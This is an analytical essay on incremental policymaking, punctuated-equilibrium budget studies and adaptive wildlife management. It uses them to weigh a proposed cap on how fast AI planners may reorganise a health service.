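The branch method deliberately leaves out important consequences. Lindblom defended this by arguing that others will take up what one decision-maker neglects. He imagined a president who plans a large programme of new highways to strengthen defence, develop the economy and ease traffic. The plan leaves out the interests of toll-road owners and the division of federal money among the states, so representatives of the owners and the states demand changes when it reaches Congress. Years later, churches notice that people are going driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and look for ways to bring them back.

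Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. According to Leslie Pal's *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom thought every important interest has a watchdog, and that together these watchdogs often protect a society's values better than any attempt to think of everything.

In a 1979 sequel, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through", Lindblom distinguished mutual adjustment from small steps. One central office could make small changes without consulting anyone, and many independent groups could bargain their way to a large change. He also admitted that mutual adjustment works badly on the biggest questions, such as the distribution of wealth, because business has a privileged position and influences what the public asks for. This weakness is serious for a scheme in which AI companies draft the plans, because although patients in the mountain districts may have a watchdog, it will seldom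 be as well funded as the supplier.

Mutual adjustment also takes time. The churches in the example needed years to notice their problem and organise. If AI could rearrange a health service every month, the groups it harmed might only be starting to organise when the third reorganisation began. A rate cap would give them time to object, which would be useful even if the planners' forecasts were excellent.

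### Popper on tracing errors to their causes

The philosopher Karl Popper made a case for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, with "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evils, which people agree on more easily than on an ideal society.

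Popper's central argument for small steps was that reformers can learn from them. Every reform has effects that nobody wanted, and reformers can learn from these only if they can tell which change produced which effect. They should therefore avoid reforms too large or complicated for anyone to make that connection.

The hospital auditors could attribute the deaths in the mountains to longer ambulance journeys because little else had changed there. This would have been harder if nine other AI-designed reforms, covering things like prescriptions, night clinics and nurses' pay, had started the same year. Ten reforms can be present or absent in 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to test in 200 hospitals if the effect of each reform depends on the others. A cap on beds wouldn't prevent this problem, because the other nine reforms might not move any beds.

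Lindblom's approach requires less knowledge of causes than Popper's. The churches in his example can respond to falling attendance without knowing that the highways caused it. This difference affects how useful it is to be able to reverse a step. To reopen the right ward, the board has to know that closing it caused the deaths, but it could station a helicopter in the mountains without knowing the cause.

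Corrections made without a diagnosis tend to pile up, though. Kawai, Lang and Li model policy as a set of rules that can become entangled, so that removing one means removing others. This creates a bias towards adding rules over deleting them. After ten years of adding helicopters, exemptions and special payments, each easy to undo at the time, the ministry might be unable to restore the original wards without dismantling half of what it had built since.

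Popper's argument also depends on people agreeing about what the error was. Rittel and Webber (1973) argue in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that policy problems have no definitive description. The deaths in the mountains could be an ambulance problem, a road problem or a shortage of rural doctors, and each description leads to a different remedy. This objection seems right for much of social policy, but it does less damage to modest claims. Everyone on the board can agree that deaths rose after the wards closed and that reopening them is worth trying.

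### Dror's three conditions

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied to Lindblom in 1964. He argued that muddling through works only under three conditions:

- The results of present policies are tolerable, so that small improvements are enough.
- The problems stay much the same from year to year.
- The available means of dealing with them stay much the same too.

The first condition is needed because small steps suit a policy that is already nearly right. Suppose hospital policies lie on a line, with the best one 10 units from the present one. The ministry doesn't know which way to go, but each year it can try a move and undo it if results get worse. With moves of 2 units, it reaches the best policy in five years, or six if it starts in the wrong direction. With a move of 10 units, it gets there in one year or two. But if the best policy is only 2 units away, a move of 10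 makes things worse in either direction, while a move of 2 in the right direction reaches it.

The other two conditions concern learning from earlier steps. If the problem or the means of addressing it changes between steps, last year's result is a poor guide to what the same step would do now.

Dror also worried that Lindblom's article would give officials an excuse for inertia. *Lindblom's lament* emphasises the persistent pull of the status quo, which would keep officials close to existing policy even when that was unwise. The fact that governments usually take small steps is therefore weak evidence that small steps are best.

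Lindblom answered the charge of inertia in 1979 by arguing that small steps don't have to be slow. Many small changes in quick succession can transform a society sooner than a large reform that comes once in a generation. This is a good defence of incrementalism, but it weakens his support for a rate cap, which limits the total amount of change rather than the size of each step. A ministry that moved 100 beds a week would be taking very small steps, yet it would move 5,200 beds in a year, well over the cap of 2,000.

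Defenders of small steps can also reply that comprehensive planning needs continuity at least as much, because a changing world disrupts a twenty-year plan more than a one-year plan. So when Dror's conditions fail, small steps may work badly but still be the best method available.

### Looking further ahead now and then

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that a series of small steps could easily go round in a circle or scatter in every direction. He also thought that bargaining among interests would neglect people who were poor or unorganised. His alternative, "mixed scanning", combines a rough look at the whole field with a close look at a few places, as a weather satellite might carry one wide-angle camera and another that zooms in on whatever the first picks up. Governments would make occasional fundamental decisions this way and work out the details through smaller ones.

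In the hospital example, the board might review the direction of the whole service every five years and vote on the total change in the number of beds. This is a sensible remedy for drift, but the review relies on the long forecasts that small steps were supposed to make unnecessary. Someone also has to decide which choices count as fundamental, and a planner who wanted to avoid a debate would call every choice a detail.

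### Steps that are too small

Some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. The political scientist Paul Schulman made this point in 1975 about the American Moon landing programme, which needed a huge commitment before it could produce anything and could not have survived on a tenth of the money. Dror (1969), in *Some Normative Implications of a Systems View of Policymaking*, similarly argued that reforms to government must pass a critical threshold before they influence the whole system.

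A cap on the size of a trial can make a good reform look bad. Suppose a regional stroke centre needs 600 patients a year to keep a specialist team in practice day and night, but the cap lets the ministry send it only 200. The trial would show high costs and no drop in deaths, and the board would cancel a reform that would have worked at full size.

One reply is that people can often divide a project's risks even if they can't divide its funding. NASA flew astronauts around the Moon and tested the lander in orbit before it attempted a landing. The ministry could build one full-sized centre instead of four small ones. This works if a single region is large enough, but not for a reform such as a national medical records system, which gets much of its value from every hospital using it.

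A trial can also be too small to show whether a plan works. Suppose two trial districts have 400 stroke patients a year, of whom 60 normally die. Chance alone moves that number by about 7 in a typical year. If the new plan cuts deaths by a tenth, it saves 6 people, and the auditors can't distinguish this from luck. With 40,000 patients nationwide, the same reduction would save 600 lives, against a typical variation of about 70. This complicates the advice to start with a small pilot, because the safest trials may be the least informative.

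Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner argued in 1979 that people can't learn much from small trials without a theory of how the system works. People need a theory to know what to measure, how long to wait, and whether a larger version would behave the same way, since some effects appear late or only above a threshold. Lindblom had considered the branch method's limited need for theory an advantage, but his critics seem to be right on this point. People who manage ecosystems through planned experiments, a practice called adaptive management, accept that they need a theory and revise it along with the policy.

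Ian Lustick, another political scientist, argued in 1980 that small steps do worse where effects change abruptly, where harm stays hidden for a long time, and where officials can't break a problem into parts they can handle separately. These features are common in the hard cases advocates of a cap have in mind. For example, the surgeon shortage takes eight years to appear, and publishing a method for forging medical records causes harm all at once.

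### Bendor's model

Jonathan Bendor turned Lindblom's claims into a formal model in 1995. He found that attacking the same problem repeatedly and having several decision-makers work on it both help if policies in different fields don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. With other realistic conflicts, these two claims fail. He found even weaker support for Lindblom's more famous claim, that it is better to search close to the present policy.

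The role of conflict is easy to see with some simple numbers (which are not Bendor's). Suppose each year's hospital plan is equally likely to make the service better or worse by 1 unit, and the board approves 80 per cent of the good plans and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The average gain is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.25$$

units a year, so repeated attempts pay off even though the board is often wrong. Now suppose that social care has an equally good board, and that every plan approved in one service costs the other 0.5 units, perhaps by hiring away its nurses. Each board approves 55 per cent of its plans, so each service loses 0.275 units a year to the other. Both services slowly get worse, although both boards choose much better than chance.

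A cap that halved the size of every plan would halve both the gains and the losses, so the services would still decline, but at half the speed. To stop the decline, whoever judges hospital plans would have to count the harm to social care.

Bendor (2015) later concluded in *Incrementalism* that the method had died out as a package but that its main components were flourishing, especially in computer science. Those components are searching near the present solution, adapting repeatedly and using many minds. Bendor thinks the other half of Lindblom's work, his criticism of comprehensive planning, has held up well. An advocate of short plans can therefore cite Lindblom fairly safely against twenty-year plans, but it is harder to use his work to show that small steps will succeed.

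### Dror's conditions and advanced AI

Dror's conditions hold much better in some fields than in others. Stroke care probably meets the first condition, because the present service is tolerable and a year's delay in improving it causes deaths but doesn't risk collapse. The security of medical records might not meet it. If AI suddenly made convincing forgeries easy to produce, the existing rules could become useless within weeks, and improving them by 5 per cent a year would be far too slow.

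The second condition, continuity in problems, holds for strokes themselves, which will be much the same next year. It fails where the problem comes from people who also have AI. Fraudsters adopt new models as soon as they can, so the fraud auditors study in November may have little in common with the fraud the ministry planned for in January.

Continuity in means seems the hardest condition to meet, because suppliers keep replacing the planning systems that the board has reviewed. The ministry could insist on keeping one version of the planner for, say, three cycles. It would miss out on better plans during that time, but it would know which system produced the plans it was judging. This would restore some continuity in means, although fraudsters would keep changing their own tools.

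### A cap that has to create its own conditions

Advocates of a rate cap reply that it would create the continuity that small steps need. If the cap lets AI change no more than 5 per cent of the health service in a year, next year's problems should resemble this year's, and the lessons of one cycle should carry over to the next.

It is reasonable to use a cap on the pace of change to create the conditions that small steps require. But the argument becomes circular if advocates then cite the past success of small steps as evidence that the cap will work. Where small steps succeeded, problems and means were mostly changing slowly already, for reasons unconnected with any cap, so those successes don't show that a cap can slow change.

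To put this more exactly, let $K$ mean that a country adopts the cap, $C$ that problems and means stay continuous, and $S$ that small steps succeed. If the cap affects success only through continuity, then

$$P(S \mid K) = P(C \mid K)\,P(S \mid C) + \big[1 - P(C \mid K)\big]\,P(S \mid \text{not } C).$$

History is mainly evidence about $P(S \mid C)$, the probability that small steps succeed given continuity. Suppose this is 0.9, and that small steps succeed only 20 per cent of the time without continuity. If the cap has a 30 per cent chance of producing continuity, the probability of success is 0.41. Even if small steps always succeeded in slow times, this would rise only to 0.44. If the cap instead had a 90 per cent chance of producing continuity, the probability would be 0.83. The result depends mostly on how likely the cap is to produce continuity, and the record of slow times provides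 very little evidence about that.

That record is also less uniform than Lindblom's account suggests. In *Policy Dynamics*, Weible notes that researchers have found small budget changes mixed with sudden large ones in the United States and about two dozen other countries.

How likely a cap is to produce continuity depends largely on what it covers. The hospital law limits changes to beds, but not how quickly patients start asking chatbots for medical advice, nurses leave for better-paid work elsewhere, or the planning systems improve. A broader cap would produce more continuity but would be much harder to define and enforce.

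Better evidence would come from cases in which people deliberately slowed a fast change and then went forward in steps. Genetic engineering may be one such case. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with precautions graded by risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later as experience accumulated.

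The slowdown gave researchers time to learn, and the rules changed in response to what they learned, which is how a revisable cap is meant to work. But only a limited number of laboratories could do the experiments, and many relied on grants that the institutes could withdraw. The feared accidents never happened, so nobody found out whether the graded steps would have caught a real danger in time.

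## Why public policy changes in jumps

Budgets offer a way to check whether governments really take small steps, as Lindblom thought, because they record thousands of decisions in the same unit. In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky turned the idea into a model of US government spending, usually called incremental budgeting. Each year an agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it received last year, and Congress grants a fixed share of the request:

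$$x_t = \beta\, y_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = \alpha\, x_t + \eta_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the request, $y_t$ is the grant, and $\xi_t$ and $\eta_t$ are random influences such as a drought or a new committee chair. If an agency asks each year for 10 per cent more than it was granted the year before, and Congress grants 95 per cent of the request, the budget grows by about 4.5 per cent a year, with some random variation.

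John Padgett showed in 1980 that if budgeting is incremental, yearly changes in spending should follow a bell curve, because the sum of many small, independent influences is close to normally distributed. Moderate departures from the average would then be fairly common, and very large ones would almost never happen. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points, only about one yearly change in 1.7 million should be more than 25 points from the average.

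### Too many tiny changes and too many huge ones

*How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) uses the standard dataset on US federal spending, which covers 60 categories from 1947 to 2014. Compared with a bell curve, far more of the 3,699 yearly changes are close to zero, fewer are moderate, and far more are huge. Spending on housing assistance, for example, rose from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975.

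The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern in 1993, after studying the history of American policy on issues such as nuclear energy and pesticides. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of little change broken by large jumps.

Researchers usually measure the pattern with L-kurtosis. Suppose someone draws four yearly changes at random and puts them in order, $X_1 \le X_2 \le X_3 \le X_4$, and then draws another two, $Y_1 \le Y_2$. L-kurtosis is

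$$\tau_4 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_4 - X_1) - 3(X_3 - X_2)\big]}{2\,\mathbb{E}\,[Y_2 - Y_1]}.$$

The top line compares the distance between the outer two changes with three times the distance between the middle two, and the bottom line puts the result on a common scale. If changes were spread evenly over some range, the four would be equally spaced on average and L-kurtosis would be 0. It is 0.123 for a normal distribution and 0.586 for US federal spending. It approaches its maximum of 1 when nearly all changes are alike and a very few are enormous. Plain kurtosis, an older measure, is 3 for a normal distribution. A single extreme value can dominate it because it uses the fourth power of each change's distance from the average.

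In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared budgets in European and North American democracies. Their "law" is that the number of budget changes of a given size falls roughly as a power of that size. They found this pattern in parliamentary and presidential systems, and in local as well as national budgets, though local ones were steadier. With an exponent of 3, changes of 40 per cent would be an eighth as common as changes of 20 per cent. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would be about one four-hundredth as common.

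Later work looked beyond established democracies. An autocrat can change a budget without winning a vote in parliament, which might make autocracies respond more smoothly. But an autocrat also hears less about problems, because people are afraid to complain and the press is censored. To find out which effect is stronger, Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary Change in Authoritarian and Democratic Regimes*, compared freer and less free periods within four countries:

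| | L-kurtosis in the less free period | L-kurtosis in the freer period |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Malta | 0.652 (direct British rule) | 0.569 (self-rule), 0.499 (2001–2011) |

Spending was steadier in the freer period every time, which suggests that good information matters more than the power to act quickly. But the differences are modest. Russia's less free years were steadier than Turkey's freer ones, so something else about a country must matter more than how free it is. Brazil's result also depends on the measure, because plain kurtosis rose from 87 to 231 in the freer period.

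### Limited attention and institutional friction

Policymakers can attend to only a few urgent problems at a time, so they leave most policies as they are while the problems those policies address grow. By the time they turn to a neglected problem, catching up may take a drastic change, and they may also overreact.

Institutional friction can also make policy change in jumps, even when everyone is paying attention. A new American law needs majorities in two chambers and usually the president's signature, and people who benefit from the old law will fight it. A small improvement is rarely worth that effort, so the law stays the same until the case for change is very strong.

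Both mechanisms seem to have delayed the expansion of Social Security, the American public pension, which is the main example in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003). After Congress revised the scheme in 1939, presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged it to go further. Attention varied, with 54 bills in 1941 but only 17 in 1943. Committees held hearings and commissions recommended reform, yet in eleven years Congress made only two minor adjustments. Then, in 1950, it raised benefits by 77 per cent and extended them to many more people. Spending, which had grown by 3 per cent the year before, grew by 25 per cent the next year and 37 per cent the year after that.

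If friction causes jumps, then decisions that are harder to make should have higher kurtosis. Jones and colleagues tested this on more than 300,000 observations from American politics and the stock market:

| Yearly or daily changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| A normal distribution, for comparison | 3 |
| Votes for the House, the Senate and the president | 3.7 to 5.9 |
| The Dow Jones share index | 7.6 |
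| Presidents' executive orders | 9.8 |
| *New York Times* coverage of political topics | 10.2 |
| Laws passed | 23.8 |
| Congressional hearings | 28 to 29 |
| Federal budgets | 60 to 85 |

The election figures compare one election with the next. The broad order fits the theory, since voting and trading shares involve little bargaining and budgets involve a lot. The details fit less well, because hearings have higher kurtosis than laws even though holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law.

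Friction turns steady pressure into jumps. Suppose circumstances call for policy to move by 1 unit every planning cycle, but the institution acts only when policy is 6 units behind. It does nothing for five cycles, then moves policy by 6 units in the sixth. Policy moves just as far in the long run as it would in steps of 1, but people experience long delays and sudden upheavals.

An institution that waits until the gap is $N$ makes a jump in one cycle out of $N$, and the L-kurtosis is $1 - 5(N-1)/N^2$. That is 0.31 when $N = 6$ and 0.76 when $N = 20$, so more friction makes policy more punctuated. A gap of 11 would give 0.587, almost exactly the American figure, but the match is a coincidence and not an estimate of the real gap, because real pressure doesn't grow so evenly.

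### How a cap could store up a jump

Now suppose a rate cap limits policy change to 0.8 a cycle, and the institution moves by that much every time. Policy still falls behind by 0.2 a cycle, so the gap reaches 6 after 30 cycles. If a gap of 6 is enough to make voters or ministers scrap the cap, the cap has only delayed the jump.

In the hospital case, the same proportions would mean that new treatments and better AI justify moving 2,500 beds a year while the law allows 2,000. After ten years the service would be 5,000 beds behind where doctors thought it should be, and after thirty years it would be 15,000 behind.

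The example still favours the cap in one respect. Over 30 cycles the uncapped institution jumps five times, and the capped one jumps once. But the interval depends heavily on how fast pressure grows. If pressure grows by $v$ a cycle, the cap is $c$ and people abandon it at a gap of $H$, it lasts

$$\frac{H}{v - c}$$

cycles when $v$ is greater than $c$, and indefinitely otherwise. Raising $v$ from 1 to 1.4 shortens its life from 30 cycles to 10, and raising $v$ to 2 shortens it to 5. AI progress could easily raise $v$ in this way, because each better model makes the existing hospitals look more out of date.

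The final jump could also exceed the gap. If a parliament repeals the cap in anger, it removes the limit on everything, and AI planners could then move far more than the 15,000 outstanding beds within months.

Hong Kong may be the closest real parallel to a stored-up jump. In a study reported by Baumgartner and colleagues, Lam and Chan argued that officials there were too insulated from the public to react until they could no longer resist the pressure, and that their response could then be "radical and extremely forceful". But Hong Kong's officials moved too little because they weren't listening, whereas a ministry under a cap might know exactly how far behind it was.

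### What fat tails prove

The stored-pressure argument draws much of its support from the fat tails (the excess of very large changes) in the budget studies, but fat tails can have causes other than pressure building up behind a barrier.

Policy may also change in jumps because the pressure on government comes in bursts. *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) argues that fat-tailed budget changes count against incrementalism only if the demands on government follow a bell curve, and that the usual argument for a bell curve requires the variance of those demands to stay constant over time. Suppose demands follow a bell curve within each year, with a standard deviation of 1 in nine years out of ten and 10 in the tenth. A government that let no pressure build up, responding to every demand at once and in exact proportion, would then produce changes with a kurtosis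 of about 25, slightly more than Jones and colleagues measured for laws.

The history of US spending gives this objection some support. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) examines spending from 1791 to 2010 and finds three periods of pure incremental budgeting, in which spending grew exponentially, separated by wars or economic collapse. A war can force a government to spend much more even if it has neglected nothing.

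Combining different kinds of spending in one distribution can also produce fat tails. Pensions change little from year to year and disaster relief changes a lot, so pooling their yearly changes gives a distribution with a tall peak and long tails, even if the changes in each follow a bell curve. Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010), in *Stability and Punctuations in Public Spending*, found that Danish and American spending had similar overall distributions, which hid large differences between categories. A ministry therefore can't tell from the distribution for the whole budget whether hospital policy is prone to jumps.

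Small spending categories also distort the results, because researchers measure changes in percentages. A fund that grows from $10,000 to $100,000 counts as a rise of 900 per cent, while a $10 billion programme that gains $200 million counts as a rise of only 2 per cent. Baumgartner and colleagues had to leave out Malta's smallest items of recent spending for this reason. In *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, Workman and Thomas (2024) removed one county's spending on capital projects, which had risen by 1.4 million per cent, from their West Virginia data.

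Workman and Thomas compared three measures of jumps on 18,834 spending changes in the state's 55 counties. Two of them, L-kurtosis and the Gini coefficient, ranked the counties in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.85. The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality, which Kaplaner and Steinebach (2022), in *Why We Should Use the GINI Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, prefer because it shows how far change is concentrated in a few periods. The third measure, which fits a fat-tailed curve called the t-distribution to all the changes, ranked a typical county 14 or 15 places away from its position in the other two rankings. Researchers who agree that budgets jump can therefore disagree about whose budgets jump most.

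The counties also have the same basic institutions, so differences in their rules can't explain why some have more extreme jumps than others. The most extreme jumps were in prosperous counties and very poor ones such as McDowell. Workman and Thomas suggest that poor counties have almost nothing to reallocate in most years and then receive a federal or state grant. The jumps in those counties happen when the money arrives, though the county government may have been ready to spend it earlier.

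Even the form of the 2009 law is uncertain. The evidence for a power law came from graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), two of whom worked on the original study, warn in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* that such graphs can mislead. In *Interdependence, Complexity, and Policy Punctuations*, Prange and Serritzlew conjecture that fat tails follow from four simple facts that must be true of any budget. If they are right, finding fat tails in another country adds little to the case for either mechanism.

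Policy does still change in jumps. Congress left Social Security almost unchanged for eleven years and then transformed it, and that is true however change is measured. But the budget figures can't show how many other jumps had the same cause.

### Markets and private firms

Jumps are also common outside government. Changes in the Dow Jones index have a kurtosis well above 3, the value for a normal distribution, even though investors don't need a committee's approval to buy shares. Epp (2015), in *Punctuated Equilibria in the Private Sector and the Stability of Market Systems*, found punctuated spending in more than 1,200 private firms. Parliaments and elections therefore can't fully explain the jumps. Limited attention would explain them better, since investors and managers overlook things just as ministers do, though sudden news could also cause them.

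How a decision is made also seems to matter. Epp argues in *The Structure of Policy Change* that decisions which combine many people's opinions, as a stock market does, are often steadier than decisions that a small group reaches by debate. The hospital board is one such group. Its members might ignore maternity care for years because stroke care takes up their meetings, and then find they need to change everything at once.

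An AI system could help by tracking every service in all 200 hospitals and telling the board which ones were falling behind. It would reduce friction much less, because a town that wants to keep its ward will resist closure however early the board sees the problem. Better monitoring might only give the board more warning of jumps it can't prevent.

### A cap that allows steady movement

The friction in the example blocks all change for five cycles, while the cap allows change in every cycle. An advocate of the cap can therefore argue that it would release pressure gradually, and that the budget studies support small, regular steps.

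Some cases fit this defence. Segal and Baumgartner cite Grace Skogstad's study of farm policy in the 1990s, in which Europe adapted its system of state support gradually and kept it, while the United States changed its system less until reformers overthrew it. They also report that *The Tortoise or the Hare* (Breunig and Koski, 2012) found less long-term growth in the parts of American state budgets that jumped more. Steady growth can add up to a large change. Spending on Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, roughly quadrupled in its first year, then grew by an average of about 7 per cent a year, from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014.

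But moving steadily in one direction doesn't usually prevent jumps. Segal and Baumgartner looked for trends, defined as four or more years of growth or decline, ignoring any one-year reversal that was offset the next year. About 65 per cent of all yearly changes belonged to a trend. If regular adjustment relieved the pressure for large changes, the changes within trends should have been closer to a bell curve than the others. They were slightly further from one, with an L-kurtosis of 0.584 against 0.574. The six categories that grew most had both long trends and very large single-year increases. Segal and Baumgartner conclude that policymakers can move in the right direction for years and still do too little, and they regard Skogstad's case as an exception.

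The budget data are probably the best evidence available on steady movement, but they don't test a cap. Nothing limited the size of the steps in those budgets, so the data can't show what would have happened if Congress had been unable to take the large ones. Congress deals with the budget every year and it still changes in jumps, which casts doubt on the hope that an annual planning cycle would be enough to keep policy up to date.

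Another problem is that a cap allows steady movement but doesn't require it. Suppose the institution that waits for a gap of 6 also comes under the cap of 0.8. It does nothing for five cycles, and in the sixth it is allowed to move by only 0.8. Even if it moved by 0.8 in every later cycle, the gap would start at 5.2 and keep growing. Capping a sluggish institution is therefore worse than either the cap or the sluggishness alone, because the cap forbids the jump that used to close the gap. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit would let a late starter catch up, but only by permitting the kind of jump that the hospital law is meant to prevent.

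Sudden shocks cause a similar problem. If an epidemic opened a gap of 10 at once, a policy limited to changes of 0.8 per cycle would need 13 cycles to close it, even if no other pressure arose in the meantime. A ministry would need an exemption for emergencies and a way to stop people from using it for ordinary delays.

The stored-pressure argument has its own weak assumption, that unmet pressure never fades. Suppose that 5 per cent of the gap disappears each cycle because people adapt or the problem passes. Under the cap, the gap levels off at 4, where the amount that disappears equals the 0.2 that policy falls behind, so it never reaches 6. Without the cap, the sluggish institution would still jump about every seven cycles. Fading is plausible for some demands, such as a fashion for a particular type of clinic, but much less plausible for the needs of a growing number of elderly patients.

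The result also depends on whether the cap slows the source of the pressure. A cap broad enough to slow AI itself, unlike the hospital law, might reduce the growth of pressure from 1 to 0.7 a cycle. Steps of 0.8 would then be enough to prevent a jump. So a narrow cap on what a government may do with AI seems more likely to lead to a jump than a broad cap on AI-driven change.

### Letting the pressure out early

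A ministry could also raise the cap before the pressure became dangerous. In the example, the gap reaches 3 after 15 cycles. If the ministry then raised the cap from 0.8 to 1.2, policy would catch up in another 15 cycles, with no step larger than 1.2. The ministry would first have to measure the gap and admit it existed.

Openness seems to make policy change more steadily. *Explaining State Budget Punctuations*, a study of all 50 American states from 1988 to 2008, found steadier spending where policy was more transparent, and more extreme changes where elections for governor were more competitive. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a related finding by Chan and Zhao, who studied Chinese regions and found fewer budget jumps where there were more labour disputes. They take the disputes as a sign of threat to the regime, which makes officials pay attention sooner. If this carries over to the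 hospitals, the mountain districts' complaints in the first year would help keep the policy stable, and a ministry that wanted the cap to last would be unwise to discourage them.

Pressure to raise the cap may be mistaken. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator raises the limit when evidence suggests that the technology is safe. A ministry that raises it because patients are tired of waiting is responding to demand, and people may want a change that will harm them eight years later. If the ministry raises the cap whenever demand is strong, the cap will give little protection against popular but harmful changes, but if it always refuses, the cap may be repealed. The ministry could publish the evidence on safety and on demand separately, so that people could at least see whether it was raising the cap because the last steps had gone well or because the waiting list had grown.

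### Jumps in AI policy

AI policy is too new to have produced the several hundred comparable changes needed for the test that researchers apply to budgets. But *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) describes how the release of well-known generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023 set off alarm about threats to humanity, and how the British government changed its approach to governing AI in response. This resembles the attention mechanism, because a new way of describing the problem changed policy quickly. It would be a case of stored pressure only if the government was catching up after years of neglect rather than reacting promptly to something new, and a single shift can't show which happened.

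Friction may also be growing. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses early AI policymaking in the United States, which at first appeared bipartisan, to study how new issues become partisan. If each party comes to oppose whatever the other proposes, even small corrections to AI policy will be hard to pass. Lawmakers might hurriedly set a rate cap after a frightening incident and then be unable to agree on the small revisions that would keep it workable.

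## Managing ecosystems by experiment and review

Fisheries and wildlife agencies have used short, revisable plans for decades. They change a living system they only partly understand, look at the results, and often set new rules the following year. Under adaptive management, they deliberately treat each policy as an experiment and revise it as they learn.

The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues developed the method in the 1970s, partly at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) covers projects such as dams, pest control and fisheries. At the time, planners usually tried to predict a project's effects once, before it began. IIASA's summary of the book, *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), gives an example of what can go wrong. Engineers diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor in South Carolina, which created a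 pool of stagnant salt water that trapped silt and made dredging more expensive. But the project also generated electricity, so returning the river to its old course was politically impractical.

### Testing rival explanations

Adaptive managers build a simple model of the system and look for several explanations that fit its history but predict different results from a new policy. They consider what they could learn from each policy when choosing one, then monitor the results and revise both the explanations and the policy.

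In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, Walters (1986) turned management by experiment into a mathematical theory. One of his examples is the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in Canada. Two curves fit the records from 1939 to 1973, but one predicts much larger catches if managers let more salmon spawn. To find out which curve is right, managers would have to accept smaller catches now and wait four years for the young fish to reach the fishery.

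Managers can give each explanation a weight, the probability that it is correct. If explanation $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gave the new observation a likelihood of $L_i$, its new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i L_i}{\sum_j w_j L_j}.$$

Suppose one model of a duck population assumes that hunting adds to the number of ducks that die each year, and another assumes that when hunters kill more ducks, fewer die of other causes. The models start with equal weights. The first predicts a population of 6.4 million and the second predicts 6.8 million. If the count is 6.4 million and random error has a standard deviation of 0.4 million, the weight of the first model rises from 50 to 62 per cent. After six years of such results, its weight would be about 95 per cent.

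### Why small changes teach so little

In passive adaptive management, people adopt the policy that looks best on current evidence and learn what they can from the results. In active adaptive management, they choose a policy partly for what they will learn from it, even if they give up something now. Managers may never settle the salmon question with the passive approach, because those who trust the less optimistic curve have no reason to let more fish spawn.

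Walters's calculations suggested that small experiments, which a cautious manager might try as a compromise, were a bad idea. According to IIASA's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986), an overview of the book, small changes have "practically no value" in resolving major uncertainties, because random variation hides their effects, and they still inconvenience the people who fish. Harvests are likely to be larger in the long run if managers either make no deliberate changes or make large, informative ones.

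The duck example shows why. If two models' predictions differ by $d$ and the random error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct model rises on average by

$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

each year. With $d$ and $\sigma$ both at 0.4 million, it takes about six years to raise the correct model's weight from 50 to 95 per cent. If a policy change half as large halves $d$, it takes 24 years. A rate cap that halves the size of each step could therefore make learning four times slower.

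Better monitoring eases this problem by reducing $\sigma$, and halving $\sigma$ is as useful as doubling $d$. Managers can also divide the system into similar parts, change some of them a great deal and leave the rest alone. A hospital law would allow this if it capped the national total at 2,000 beds rather than capping each region separately. The ministry could then reorganise one region thoroughly and use the others for comparison, so the experiment would be large enough to learn from even though the national change was small.

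### Thirty years of duck-hunting rules

The regulation of duck hunting in the United States is one of the best-documented examples of adaptive management. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes a yearly cycle that began in 1995. Crews count ducks from the air, biologists fit ducks with numbered leg bands to estimate what share of them hunters kill, and hunters report their catch in questionnaires. A computer then works out which of four fixed options would give the largest total harvest over the long run: a closed season, or a restrictive, moderate or liberal one. Along the Mississippi migration route, for example, a restrictive season lasts 30 days and a liberal one 60.

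The Service began with four equally weighted models of the mallard population, each pairing one of two theories about survival with one of two about breeding. *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (2011) reports that by 2007 the evidence favoured the theory that hunting deaths add to natural ones, which led to a more cautious policy.

But the seasons hardly changed, because mallards were plentiful enough to justify liberal rules even under the more cautious policy. Humburg and Schmidt note that liberal rules have applied since 1995 and that the yearly duck harvest in the United States and Canada ranged only from 13.1 million birds in 2004 to 17.1 million in 2011. The Service again found liberal seasons best for 2025, after counting 6.61 million mallards in the middle of the continent.

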